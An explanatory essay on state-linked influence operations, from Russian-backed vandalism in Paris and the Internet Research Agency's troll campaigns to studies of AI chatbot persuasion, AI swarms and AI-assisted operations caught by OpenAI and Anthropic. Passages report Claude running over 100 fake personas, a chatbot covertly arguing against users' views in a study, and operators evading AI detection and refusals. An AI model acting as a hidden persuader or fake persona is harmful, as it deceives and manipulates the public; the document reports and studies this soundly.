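At the end of October 2023, about three weeks after Hamas attacked Israel, some 250 blue Stars of David appeared on buildings in and around Paris. Many people took them as a threat to Jews. Police had already arrested a couple from Moldova for painting similar stars, who said someone had paid them.

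On 9 November the French foreign ministry accused a Russian network of spreading pictures of the stars. The ministry had found 1,095 automated accounts that published 2,589 posts about them on X. The network posted photographs about two days before ordinary users did, which suggests it knew about the stars in advance. *Le Monde* later reported that French intelligence blamed Russia's security service, the FSB, for the painting itself.

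In May 2024 vandals painted red hands on the Holocaust memorial in Paris, and in October 2025 a French court convicted four Bulgarians over the vandalism. *The Red Hands of the Kremlin*, a newsletter article, describes reported links between one of them, Mircho Angelov, and both the sabotage of cash machines in Moldova and a training camp in Bosnia where Moldovans learned to use weapons and drones. If these links are right, the vandalism was part of a wider business in paid disruption, and the people hired for it need not care about the cause.

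In September 2025, passers-by found pigs' heads outside nine mosques in the Paris area, several with President Macron's name written on them. A farmer in Normandy told police that he had sold about ten heads to two men in a car with Serbian number plates. Later that month Serbia arrested 11 people and accused them of acting on the instructions of a foreign intelligence service, which it did not name. According to the Serbian authorities, the group left the pigs' heads and also threw green paint on synagogues and the Holocaust memorial in Paris, which would mean that the same people tried to frighten both Muslims and Jews.

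Both communities had good reason to believe that the threats came from fellow citizens, because France already had many genuine attacks on Jews and Muslims. Jewish organizations recorded 1,676 antisemitic acts in 2023, up from 436 the year before. But the increase began with the Hamas attack, before the stars appeared, so it doesn't measure their effect. Nobody appears to have surveyed people before and after either incident to see whether it changed how French Jews, Muslims and others felt about one another. Political and religious leaders condemned the pigs' heads, and no wave of reprisals followed.

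Identifying the culprits quickly may help prevent such reprisals, as it may have done at Sherif's second camp. But if people start to assume that foreign agents are behind every swastika or pig's head, they may also dismiss attacks by their own neighbours.

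## Online influence operations and their measured effects

Placing pigs' heads outside mosques in Paris required people on the spot, and some of them were caught. On social media, office workers in another country can pose as extremists on both sides of a dispute, and the platforms can later work out who saw their posts. Researchers can therefore measure the audience for these operations much better than they could for forged letters or graffiti. Most of their evidence concerns one Russian company's campaign in the United States.

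### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that paid people to post online under false names. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to the Kremlin, owned it and admitted in 2023 that he had founded it. *Leaders or Followers?* (Balasubramanian, Bilgic and colleagues, 2022) reports that its staff began by writing favourable comments on Russian websites after Vladimir Putin won the presidency again in 2012. The agency turned to the United States around 2014. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022) reports that it had more than 80 employees targeting American audiences by July 2016. These employees worked 12-hour shifts so that they could post when Americans were awake.

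The employees posted under false identities. Researchers at Clemson University sorted the agency's Twitter accounts by role. "Right Trolls" posed as conservative Americans, and many "Left Trolls" posed as Black activists. Other accounts imitated local news services, spread made-up scares or joined popular word games.

An account that only attacked people would have drawn few followers, so employees first posted things their target group already liked. One Instagram account shared jokes about Kermit the Frog and then the Simpsons before it became "Army of Jesus", a page for conservative Christians. Balasubramanian and colleagues cite research by Philip Howard and others, who found that some accounts gained real influence in online communities after months of blending in with committed American users. The agency may also have tested its material on Reddit, a discussion site, where its activity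 often came about a week before similar activity on Twitter. Soviet forgers had also impersonated American extremists, but they could not find out so quickly which messages people passed on.

Once an account had an audience, its operators posted more about politics. Conservative personas supported Donald Trump and warned about immigrants and Muslims. Personas aimed at Black Americans posted about police violence, and before the election some urged followers not to vote or to choose a minor candidate. Investigators concluded that the agency wanted both to help Trump and to set Americans against one another. It could pursue both goals at once by angering left-wing voters and discouraging them from voting.

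### Two protests in Houston

In May 2016 the agency brought two hostile groups to the same street. Its Facebook page Heart of Texas, which promoted Texan independence along with guns and barbecue, called a rally to "Stop Islamification of Texas" for noon on 21 May outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston (Texas Tribune, 2017). Another of the agency's pages, United Muslims of America, called a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time. According to San Antonio Current, the pages had about 250,000 and 320,000 likes, and the agency spent some $200 advertising the two events.

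The agency used a real local event, the opening of a library at the center, as its pretext. Heart of Texas defended its protest to a local newspaper, Houston Press (2017). "Last time we checked, Houston was predominantly Christian city," its spokesperson said, leaving out an "a" as many Russian speakers do.

A later Houston Press article reported that about 10 people came to protest against the center, some with Confederate flags, and about 60 came to oppose them. The two sides shouted at each other, but there was no violence. Nobody from Heart of Texas turned up. KHOU, a local television station, put the anti-Muslim group at about a dozen. For their opponents, it quoted David Michael Smith of the Houston Socialist Movement, who said "we got about 135 people" there.

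Smith's remark suggests that local activists, rather than the agency's Muslim page, brought many of the counter-protesters. The page may have brought some, but nobody knows how many. The anti-Muslim protest is easier to attribute to the agency because the agency called it through a page run from St Petersburg and no local organizer appeared. Only about one person came for every 25,000 who had liked that page, though many of those people must have lived far from Houston.

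The event the agency created in Houston exploited a division that already existed. The protesters already disliked Muslims, and the local activists were already prepared to oppose them. The event was still dangerous, because Texans may carry rifles in public and the organizers had no reason to keep the groups apart. The confrontation cost $200, and at that price such attempts are worth making even if they rarely succeed.

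### Did the agency start disputes or join them?

To find out who spoke first, Balasubramanian and colleagues collected about 38 million tweets from 2016 and 2017 by the agency, members of Congress, journalists and some 71,000 politically interested ordinary users. They then looked for "word spikes", when the number of accounts in a group using a word suddenly jumped. If a word spiked in one group up to four days before it spiked in another, they counted the first group as leading.

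The agency led about 35% of the spikes on the election but under 5% of those on the military. It also led fairly often on race and entertainment. It tweeted often about violent attacks but rarely led on them, probably because users can't tweet about an attack before it happens. When Balasubramanian and colleagues compared the agency with ordinary users alone, the users led more often on every topic, including the election, where the agency came first a little over 40% of the time.

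The agency's figure of 35% is about what chance alone would produce. The agency accounted for about 10,000 of the spikes in the data, compared with 20,000 for ordinary users, 4,000 for members of Congress and 1,000 for journalists. If spikes from different groups were paired at random, about 70% of the pairs would include the agency, and it would come first in half of those, or 35% of all pairs. This comparison is rough because both spikes in a real pair involve the same word. But on most topics the agency came first only 15% to 25% of the time, so it seems to have followed more often than it led.

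Even when the agency tweeted about a topic first, it did not necessarily cause the tweets that followed. Its use of the word "march" jumped on 19 January 2017, and 1,860 ordinary users tweeted the word in the next four days. But both were responding to the Women's March of 21 January, which American organizers had been planning since November. For this reason, Balasubramanian and colleagues make no causal claim, although they argue that a group that speaks early has more chance to shape a conversation.

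They also say the agency invented language, citing an account that called refugees "rapefugees". But a leader of Pegida, a German anti-immigrant movement, wore a T-shirt with that word in January 2016. The agency had little need to invent insults because it could often borrow them from real extremists.

*Manufactured Divisiveness* (Ferrara, 2026) examined 25 million tweets from seven campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states, to see which divisions they target. Ferrara used a language model to check a selection of tweets likely to be hostile, and it flagged 5,457. Of these, 50.1% attacked people for an identity such as their religion or race, 30.4% attacked parties or politicians, and 19.5% attacked foreign states and their policies.

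| Campaign | Identity | Partisan | Geopolitical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency | 61% | 33% | 6% |
| Another Russian campaign | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Iran, first campaign | 32% | 4% | 64% |
| Iran, second campaign | 30% | 20% | 51% |
| Venezuela, first campaign | 4% | 94% | 2% |
| Venezuela, second campaign | 23% | 75% | 2% |
| Bengali-language campaign | 48% | 48% | 3% |

These are shares of the flagged tweets, not of all 25 million, most of which Ferrara's model never checked. The sorting is also imprecise. It matched a human expert's judgement on 68% of a test set, and experts often disagreed with each other about the hardest cases.

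In a separate sample of the agency's tweets, 61% of the Right Trolls' identity attacks targeted Muslims and 24% targeted immigrants. The Left Trolls most often attacked racial or ethnic groups. Americans had argued about race, immigration and Islam long before 2014, so the agency was at most amplifying these divisions. Ferrara calls the seven campaigns' output "manufactured divisiveness", but he measured what they posted, not whether it made anyone more hostile.

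### How many people saw the posts?

Facebook estimated that 126 million people could have seen the agency's content over two years. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about 32 million American Twitter users could have seen the agency's tweets in the eight months before the 2016 election. The study used a survey of 1,496 people who had shared their account names, along with every tweet by the accounts those people followed. About 63% of them could have seen at least one of the agency's tweets, which is equivalent to 32 million of America's 51 million adult Twitter users.

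But seeing one tweet in eight months hardly matters. In the last month of the campaign, respondents had an average of 4 of the agency's tweets a day in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The typical respondent had none that month. Just 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of all exposures to the agency's tweets, and 10% accounted for 98%. Exposure to news media was much less concentrated, with 1% of respondents accounting for 24% of it.

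The tweets also went mainly to people who already agreed with them. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Few people followed the agency's accounts directly. By election day, 75% to 80% of exposures came from retweets, mostly by ordinary users whom the respondents followed.

Eady and colleagues could count only tweets that people might have seen. Facebook's records are better because they show which posts appeared on someone's screen. Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used these records in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* to study 49 networks that misled people about who was behind them. Between June 2020 and February 2021, these networks reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook (15% of its users) and 3 million on Instagram (2%). A post counted as viewed if it was on the screen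 for more than a quarter of a second.

For people who saw any of this content in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of 0.3% of the political posts they viewed on Facebook. Even for the 1% with the highest proportion, it made up about 3%.

Three of the 49 networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached, and none was run by a foreign government. The largest, which reached 13.4 million Facebook users, belonged to Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point USA. The second, with about 10 million, was a group in Kosovo that had taken over a comedy page. It posted memes and links to websites that copied Fox News articles, apparently to earn money from visitors. The third also seems to have been run to make money. In all, 36 of the 49 sought profit rather than influence.

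The five Russian networks each reached only about 2,000 to 30,000 Facebook users, and Rally Forge reached more than 200 times as many people as all five combined. The Russian campaign of 2016 may have reached more people, because by 2020 Facebook was looking for such accounts and removed some of them before they had built an audience. Appel and colleagues could study only the networks that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had found and kept data on. Meta paid for the research and employs some of the authors, but it had no right to approve the results.

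Ordinary users did most of the distribution here too. Rally Forge's accounts reached 1.3 million people directly, but 13 million saw its posts because users outside the network shared them. Across all the networks, fewer than 6% of the Facebook users who saw such posts shared them. A deceptive network evidently depends on a small number of citizens willing to share its posts. The Kosovo group's success also suggests that a large American audience for partisan material already existed, since people with no known stake in the country's politics could make a business of supplying it.

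### Did the posts change anyone's mind?

Eady and colleagues surveyed the same people in April and October 2016, then asked how they had voted. Respondents gave their views on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border and a ban on Muslims entering the country. They also said where they thought Trump and his opponent, Hillary Clinton, stood on each. The researchers used the distance between where respondents placed the two candidates to measure how polarized they thought the election was.

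People with more of the agency's tweets in their feeds did not move towards Trump's positions or come to see the candidates as further apart. The estimated relationships were tiny, around 0.05 standard deviations. Exposure was also not significantly related to how people voted. The best estimate was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a confidence interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

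Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, had already reached a similar result for late 2017. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter, and compared those who interacted with the agency's accounts with those who didn't. They found that interacting with the accounts had no substantial effect on any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour over a month. The people most likely to interact with the accounts were very interested in politics, used Twitter more than once a day and followed mostly like-minded people. Bail and colleagues suggest that the accounts may have failed to sow discord because they mainly reached people who were already highly polarized.

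This was a weaker test than the study by Eady and colleagues, because Twitter had removed many of the agency's accounts by late 2017. But the two studies covered different people and periods and measured contact differently, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the posts did not change many people's opinions.

*Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (Dutta, Hanscom and colleagues, 2021) seems to contradict them. It compares the tweets of 4,895 English-language users before and after the agency's accounts first contacted them; those accounts had mentioned, replied to and retweeted these users. All the groups examined tweeted more after contact and mentioned both candidates more often. For example, among people with fewer than 5,000 followers who engaged with the agency's accounts, average monthly tweets rose from about 430 to 580, mentions of Trump's account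 from about 7 to 17, and mentions of Clinton's from about 2 to 4.

The effect of contact is hard to separate from the effect of the presidential campaign. The agency first contacted more of these people in 2015 than in any other year, so for many of them the campaign took place after contact. A random sample of Twitter users also mentioned the candidates more as the election approached. The contacted users mentioned them even more, but the agency may have picked people who were already becoming more political. Dutta and colleagues write that they cannot show cause and effect, and that a better comparison group would be people who discussed the same topics but were not contacted.

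Their measures also have little to do with division. Someone who tweets more about Trump is not necessarily more hostile to Trump's supporters or opponents. The tone of the tweets became slightly more negative in three of the four groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the largest change in a group's average was from 0.023 to 0.015.

Comparing people who saw an influence operation's posts with people who didn't can easily mislead, because the two groups may already have differed. In the 2020 data, Appel and colleagues had enough survey participants to study the possible effects of only two networks, both run for profit from the Balkans. People who saw these networks' posts were worse at telling true claims from false ones and clicked on more partisan news. Most of these differences disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, ideology, trust in the media and other characteristics people had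 before seeing the posts. But they warn that this doesn't prove the networks were harmless, because other hidden differences could be masking an effect.

### What the null results can rule out

The value of a null result, a failure to find an effect, depends on how small an effect the study could have detected. For 17 of 18 measures of issue positions and perceived polarization, Eady and colleagues could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That excludes a large change of opinion. But they also cite a large experiment in which targeted advertisements moved opinions by only about 0.01 standard deviations. The agency's posts could have been several times as effective as those advertisements without the survey detecting it.

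The result for votes is more informative. At the top of the margin of error, a net 0.78% of Twitter users would have switched from Clinton to Trump, or about 0.16% of American adults, since only about a fifth of them used Twitter. Each switch changes the gap between the candidates by two votes, so the gap would change by about 0.3 points. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, and Clinton could not have won the election without taking Wisconsin or a state where Trump's lead was larger. If the effect was similar across states, the agency's tweets are very unlikely to have decided the election by changing their readers' votes. The margin of error also rules out an effect as large as the 2.3 points that Serbian radio added to the extreme nationalist vote in Croatian villages.

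But an average can hide a large effect on a few people. Since 1% of the respondents had 70% of the exposures, the evidence about heavy exposure comes mostly from about 15 people. One percent of all American Twitter users is about 510,000 people. If the agency's posts had radicalized 1% of those 510,000, they would have created about 5,000 new extremists, and the survey would probably not have included any of them.

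The same problem makes surveys almost useless for studying political violence. If none of 1,496 respondents commits an attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 500, which would be 100,000 people among America's Twitter users. One person can do a great deal of harm. In December 2016 a man fired a rifle in a Washington pizzeria because he believed an online story that children were being held there. Americans did the most to spread that story. Investigators have not publicly traced a killing to the agency's posts. A large wave of attacks would have shown up in police records, but a survey of attitudes could not rule out a few attacks prompted by the posts.

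Both studies also have gaps. Eady and colleagues asked how far apart the candidates stood, not how much Republicans and Democrats disliked each other. Bail and colleagues asked about feelings towards the other party, but only over a month when the campaign was past its peak. Neither study provides much evidence about Facebook or Instagram, where the agency had some of its largest audiences. Bail told PsyPost (2019) that his team also did not examine whether trolls influenced public trust or the news cycle.

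News coverage could have carried the agency's messages to people who never saw its posts. Researchers have found American news outlets quoting its tweets as the opinions of ordinary citizens. Two of Trump's sons and his campaign manager, Kellyanne Conway, shared posts from an agency account that posed as a group of Tennessee Republicans. If such messages influenced television viewers as much as Twitter users, comparing Twitter users who had more and less exposure to the agency's posts would miss the effect.

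Almond and colleagues looked for these wider effects on Russian public holidays, when the agency's English-language tweeting fell by about 35%. Most of these holidays mean nothing to Americans, so if trolling influenced American politics within a day, the drop in tweeting should have produced a change. In betting markets on the 2016 election, the Republicans' estimated chance of winning was about one percentage point lower on Russian holidays, and the Democrats' was about one point higher.

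This is the best evidence that the agency had an effect beyond its own readers, but it is fragile. The result rests on 15 holidays, and campaign news on a few of them could produce a one-point difference. International Women's Day in 2016, for example, was also the day of several primary elections. Betting odds show what gamblers expect, which may change even if no voter changes sides. If trolling works by slowly shaping opinion, it is also surprising that a one-day pause would affect the odds so quickly. Almond and colleagues found no effect of the holidays on the general mood of English-language tweets, on the stock market or on early odds for the 2020 election. The 2016 odds also concern who would win, so even a real effect on them would not show that Americans came to dislike each other more.

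An influence operation can also do harm if people believe it worked. Eady and colleagues suggest that the agency may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that its campaign had succeeded. Doubts about whether Trump had won fairly in 2016 may have made Americans more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. Just before the 2018 midterm elections, a website that claimed to speak for the agency boasted that it controlled thousands of accounts and had already decided the results. The website offered no proof, but a boast like this can do harm without proof if it is publicized.

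In a YouGov poll that November, about two-thirds of Democrats said Russia had probably or definitely tampered with vote tallies in 2016 to help Trump. Investigators had found no evidence that anyone changed a vote. The agency's posts can't be the only cause of this belief, since Russian military intelligence had also stolen and leaked Democratic emails and probed state election systems. American politicians and journalists then argued for years about what the interference meant.

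Russia's interference in the 2016 election gave Democrats and Republicans, who already distrusted each other, something new to disagree about. Many Democrats took it as a reason to doubt Trump's victory, while many Republicans saw the investigations as an attempt to overturn the result. Americans did not unite against Russia the way the boys at Sherif's second camp had united against the staff.

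## What AI adds to influence operations

The Internet Research Agency needed shifts of employees to pose as Americans online. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of that work for very little money. But the agency also had too few readers, and AI is less helpful for attracting them.

### What becomes cheaper and what stays scarce

An influence operation first needs a dispute to join. An AI model can help find one by reading local news in many languages and summarizing what people are angry about. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a report by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes some of its users in China, who were probably employees of a technology company working for provincial governments. They posed as Americans and complained that data centers were raising electricity bills, using a regional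 American newspaper's reporting as material for comic strips. Many Americans were already making this complaint, and anyone with a search engine could have found it, so AI probably saved the operators little effort in finding a dispute.

AI lets operators produce text at almost no cost, and the text is often better written. A model rarely makes the kind of mistake that hinted at a Russian author behind the Heart of Texas page, though its writing has other recognizable patterns. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes operators who asked for text without long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI. In one article on a Ghanaian news site, someone had deleted the dashes and left the text garbled.

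AI also makes fake personas easier to run, because a model can keep track of a character's job, family and opinions for months. The Chinese employees posed as immigrants, students, mothers and investors. One of their work reports recommended building trust with posts about daily life, much as the Internet Research Agency had done with jokes about Kermit the Frog. But a persona is no longer useful once the platform deletes its account. Another Chinese operator, in a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, reported losing almost 200 accounts within days.

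A Russian operation shows how much distribution matters. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The wording also varied, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the difference in followers is a much more likely explanation for the gap in views.

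Operators can also have a model rewrite their posts in response to feedback, but the feedback has to come from readers. If 1% of readers would share one version of a post and 2% would share another, an operator would need roughly 2,300 views of each version to detect the difference reliably. An account that gets 57 views per post would have to publish each version about 40 times.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

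A model can hold thousands of conversations at once, while a troll farm could never employ enough people to argue with every reader. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in conversations about 707 political issues, with 76,977 British adults taking part. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people's opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Talking to GPT-4.5 moved people about 50% further than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the change.

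Facts, or apparent facts, persuaded people most effectively. Models told to give information were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to each person added less than half a point, which counts against the common fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting their personal data. The most persuasive versions also tended to make more false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to be about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so an operator doesn't need access to a leading company's model.

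*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage apparently came from making more claims in the same conversation.

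Most of the effect faded. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated their opinions again. Among them, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate test, AI raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a possible pound, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

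These participants had agreed to take part in a study and were paid for it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) comes closer to everyday use. People first used a chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them unknowingly used a version instructed to argue against their view of a universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their views moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. The hidden version rarely had a chance to raise the subject.

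A fake persona in a political discussion group can raise politics at any time, so it would have more opportunities to do so than that chatbot. But other members can ignore it, and few strangers will argue with it for nine minutes.

Distrust of foreigners may do little to protect people from AI persuasion. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether people thought it was American or Chinese, although they said they trusted the foreign one less. Partisan distrust seems to matter more, since *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that chatbots persuade people less when they seem politically biased. A foreign operator may therefore gain more by hiding which side it is on than by hiding its country.

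### Opinions and hostility

All these experiments measured opinions on issues or donations to charity. Someone can come to support a universal basic income without disliking its opponents more. In the polarization formula, a change of opinion on one policy may leave Δ, the distance between groups, unchanged.

Ordinary use of AI may make political arguments more polite. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that online political comments became more polarized in their views but less hostile in tone around the launch of ChatGPT, and argues that comments written with a model's help contain fewer insults. But people who post politer comments may not feel friendlier, and an operator can ask a model for insults. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying, but an operator who runs a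 freely available model can remove such restraints.

In an experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, 1,256 users of X installed software that reordered their feeds for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts, and the software moved these posts up for some people and down for others. People who saw more of them felt about 2 points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer felt about 2 points warmer.

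This is good evidence that hostile posts can amplify a division, at least for a short time. But the posts already existed, and the researchers controlled the order in which people saw them. An influence operation controls only its own accounts. Its operators can use AI to write as many hostile posts as they want, but they still have to get those posts into people's feeds, where the posts compete with hostile ones by real citizens.

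### Months with a trusted voice

Lasting personas might have more influence than single conversations, because people come to trust voices they hear every week. The best evidence comes from real people who make videos for social media. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators from August to December. Some creators posted mainly about politics, while others posted mainly about subjects such as food or fashion and only occasionally mentioned a policy issue.

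The main results are for people who could earn $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators. They watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator. Around the election, their policy views were about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those of people who had followed completely non-political creators. In January, when they could direct money to political causes, they gave about 10 percentage points more to liberal causes over conservative ones.

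Part of the difference in views arose because the comparison group became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues suggest that following any creator led people to spend more time on social media, where conservative content was doing well. But people who followed the liberal creators also donated differently from a group that had no creators to follow, so the liberal creators probably had an effect.

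The mainly non-political creators changed policy views at least as much as the political ones, even though they posted far fewer political videos. Their followers also rated them as more informative and trustworthy. This suggests that the Internet Research Agency was right to start with jokes and religious pictures, although its accounts had no measurable effect on their readers' opinions.

Participants who followed progressive creators also came to like the Democratic Party more and the Republican Party less, especially if the creators were mainly political. Liking a party less is closer to hostility than changing one's mind about a policy is, but it is different from hating the people who vote for that party. The creators did not make their followers more likely to vote or to attend protests.

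AI could keep thousands of friendly personas active for months, but the experiment does not show that people would trust them as they trust a person they see on video. Attention can also be expensive. Participants in the experiment could earn up to $180 each in quiz rewards, and people who received only recommendations watched far less. At that price, buying the attention of a million people could cost up to $180 million.

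### AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define an AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different voices, and adapt to people's responses. It would hold conversations, adapt quickly, and work across several platforms with little human supervision.

They argue that cost and speed limited human-run operations such as the Internet Research Agency's. An AI swarm could place many seemingly independent voices in the same discussion, so that a rare opinion looked common and people adjusted their views to match. It could also give each community a different false account of events, making it harder for the communities to agree on anything. And if people discovered the swarm, they might start to dismiss real opponents as bots.

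Whether an AI swarm would work depends on why the agency's campaign had so little measurable effect. If the agency had too few employees, a swarm solves that problem. If most people were not interested or already had firm opinions, a swarm might only produce more posts that people ignore. It could reach these people by replying in discussions they already follow, instead of waiting for them to follow its accounts. But replying to many strangers would give the platform more chances to notice it.

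Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as things that could happen under certain conditions, not as things that have happened. A follow-up on Africa, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It describes a ladder with four levels:

1. People use AI to write or translate posts.
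2. People direct a set of AI personas.
3. AI personas adapt their messages and targets with less supervision.
4. A swarm also revises its own intermediate goals.

One documented case falls somewhere between the second and third levels. In April 2025 Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, reported that a commercial influence service had used Claude to run more than 100 personas on X and Facebook. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided when each should comment on, like or share a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

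Schroeder and colleagues expect influence operations in Africa to combine people and AI before autonomous swarms appear. Models perform worse in many African languages than in English, so an operation would need local people who know the language and have some standing in the community. The software that platforms use to find such operations also works less well in these languages. Only about 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most common source of news. But journalists, politicians and religious leaders are among those online, and they could repeat false claims to everyone else. These are forecasts, and the two countries that Schroeder and colleagues examine most closely, Mali and Ethiopia, were already in armed conflict.

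Simulations can explore how a swarm might behave, but their results depend on what the researchers assume about people. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated a social network with 10,000 civilians and 1,000 AI operators who went through ten stages of a campaign. Each time a civilian saw a relevant post, a formula set how far their opinion moved:

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

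In this formula, Δ is the change in opinion, not the distance between groups. A language model rates how persuasive the post is (p) and which direction it points in (d), and gives a confidence score for that rating (γ). The civilian's trust in the source is τ, and r reduces the effect of seeing the same post again. The term u is how easily that person changes, and λ is how easily that kind of opinion changes.

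The simulated campaigns lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with matching simulations without operators. They raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each. Opinions about public institutions also became more spread out, but the simulation did not test whether groups became hostile to each other.

Unless trust can be negative, the formula also rules out backlash, because a post in favour of Russia can never make a civilian trust Russia less. Russian television did make some pro-Western Ukrainians trust Russia less. The simulation also favours the operators by assuming one for every ten civilians. At that ratio, a campaign aimed at the 51 million American adults who used Twitter in 2016 would need about 5 million accounts. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate persuasion in the real world.

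### Operations that investigators have caught

Influence operators now use AI routinely. Google reported in January 2025 that they used its Gemini models for research, translation and drafting, and that Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of this use.

OpenAI rates influence operations on a scale from 1, for posts that stay on one platform and do not spread, to 6, for operations that lead to a change of policy or a call for violence. Its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian operation that OpenAI named "Dark Clark". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that this was the first level 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted.

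| Operation | Main purpose | Reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two campaigns from China | Criticize American technology policy | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| "Fish Food", from Russia | Praise Russia and criticize Ukraine | 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one prompt | 3 |
| "Trolling Stone", from several countries | Defend an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Usually under 10 reactions per Facebook post; some articles on regional news sites | 4 |
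| "No Bell", from Russia | Praise Russia and criticize the West in Africa | About 3,000 followers for one Facebook page; articles on African news sites | 4 |
| "Dark Clark", from Russia | Damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America | False stories in news outlets, according to the operators | 5 |

The operations with the highest ratings got their material into news outlets that already had readers. "Dark Clark" mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for a superior. It also ran a fake research center. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that local employees did much of the center's research without knowing they worked for Russians. An Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles in the press under the names of invented journalists.

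Other operators have tried to gain trust by using the names of real experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank in Israel that published copied academic work and an index favourable to Russia. One of its listed authors did not know the website was using her name until Fortune (2026) contacted her. Others had died before the think tank existed. The campaign seems to have reached relatively few people.

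AI has not removed the need for staff either. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement said 300 people in one province worked on a campaign against critics of the government, with similar teams elsewhere. According to the user, one unit published more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them received over 300 shares or comments. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, but the campaign apparently went ahead with other tools. OpenAI later found some of its videos on YouTube, none with more than four views.

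The same user claimed more success in harassing individual dissidents, some of whom posted less or gave up. Thousands of cheap accounts may be better suited to harassing individuals than to influencing the public, because the target has to read the messages, whereas the public can ignore them.

Low engagement in these reports does not prove that AI-assisted operations always fail, because OpenAI can describe only the operators it catches. Careful operators may escape notice or run models on their own computers, and banned ones may simply switch to a competitor. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian group that returned after an earlier report exposed it, and that used other companies' AI tools to make videos.

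Most of the operations in the table tried to change the reputation of a country or a person, not to set two groups against each other. Those that touched on domestic divisions used existing disputes, such as those over data centers in the United States and immigration in Japan. These operations could at most have amplified the disputes, and they probably didn't because they had so few readers.

### AI ads in American campaigns

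Domestic politicians have far more money for AI-made messages than foreign operators do. Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, reported in November 2026 that political groups had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in that month's US midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party ran about 90% of the ads. The most ambitious foreign campaign that the "Fish Food" operators proposed was estimated to cost up to $600,000 a year.

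The $187 million paid for showing the ads to people. AI can lower the cost of producing an ad, but not the cost of airtime. American campaigns can advertise openly, and voters already know their candidates, while a foreign operator has to hide who is paying.

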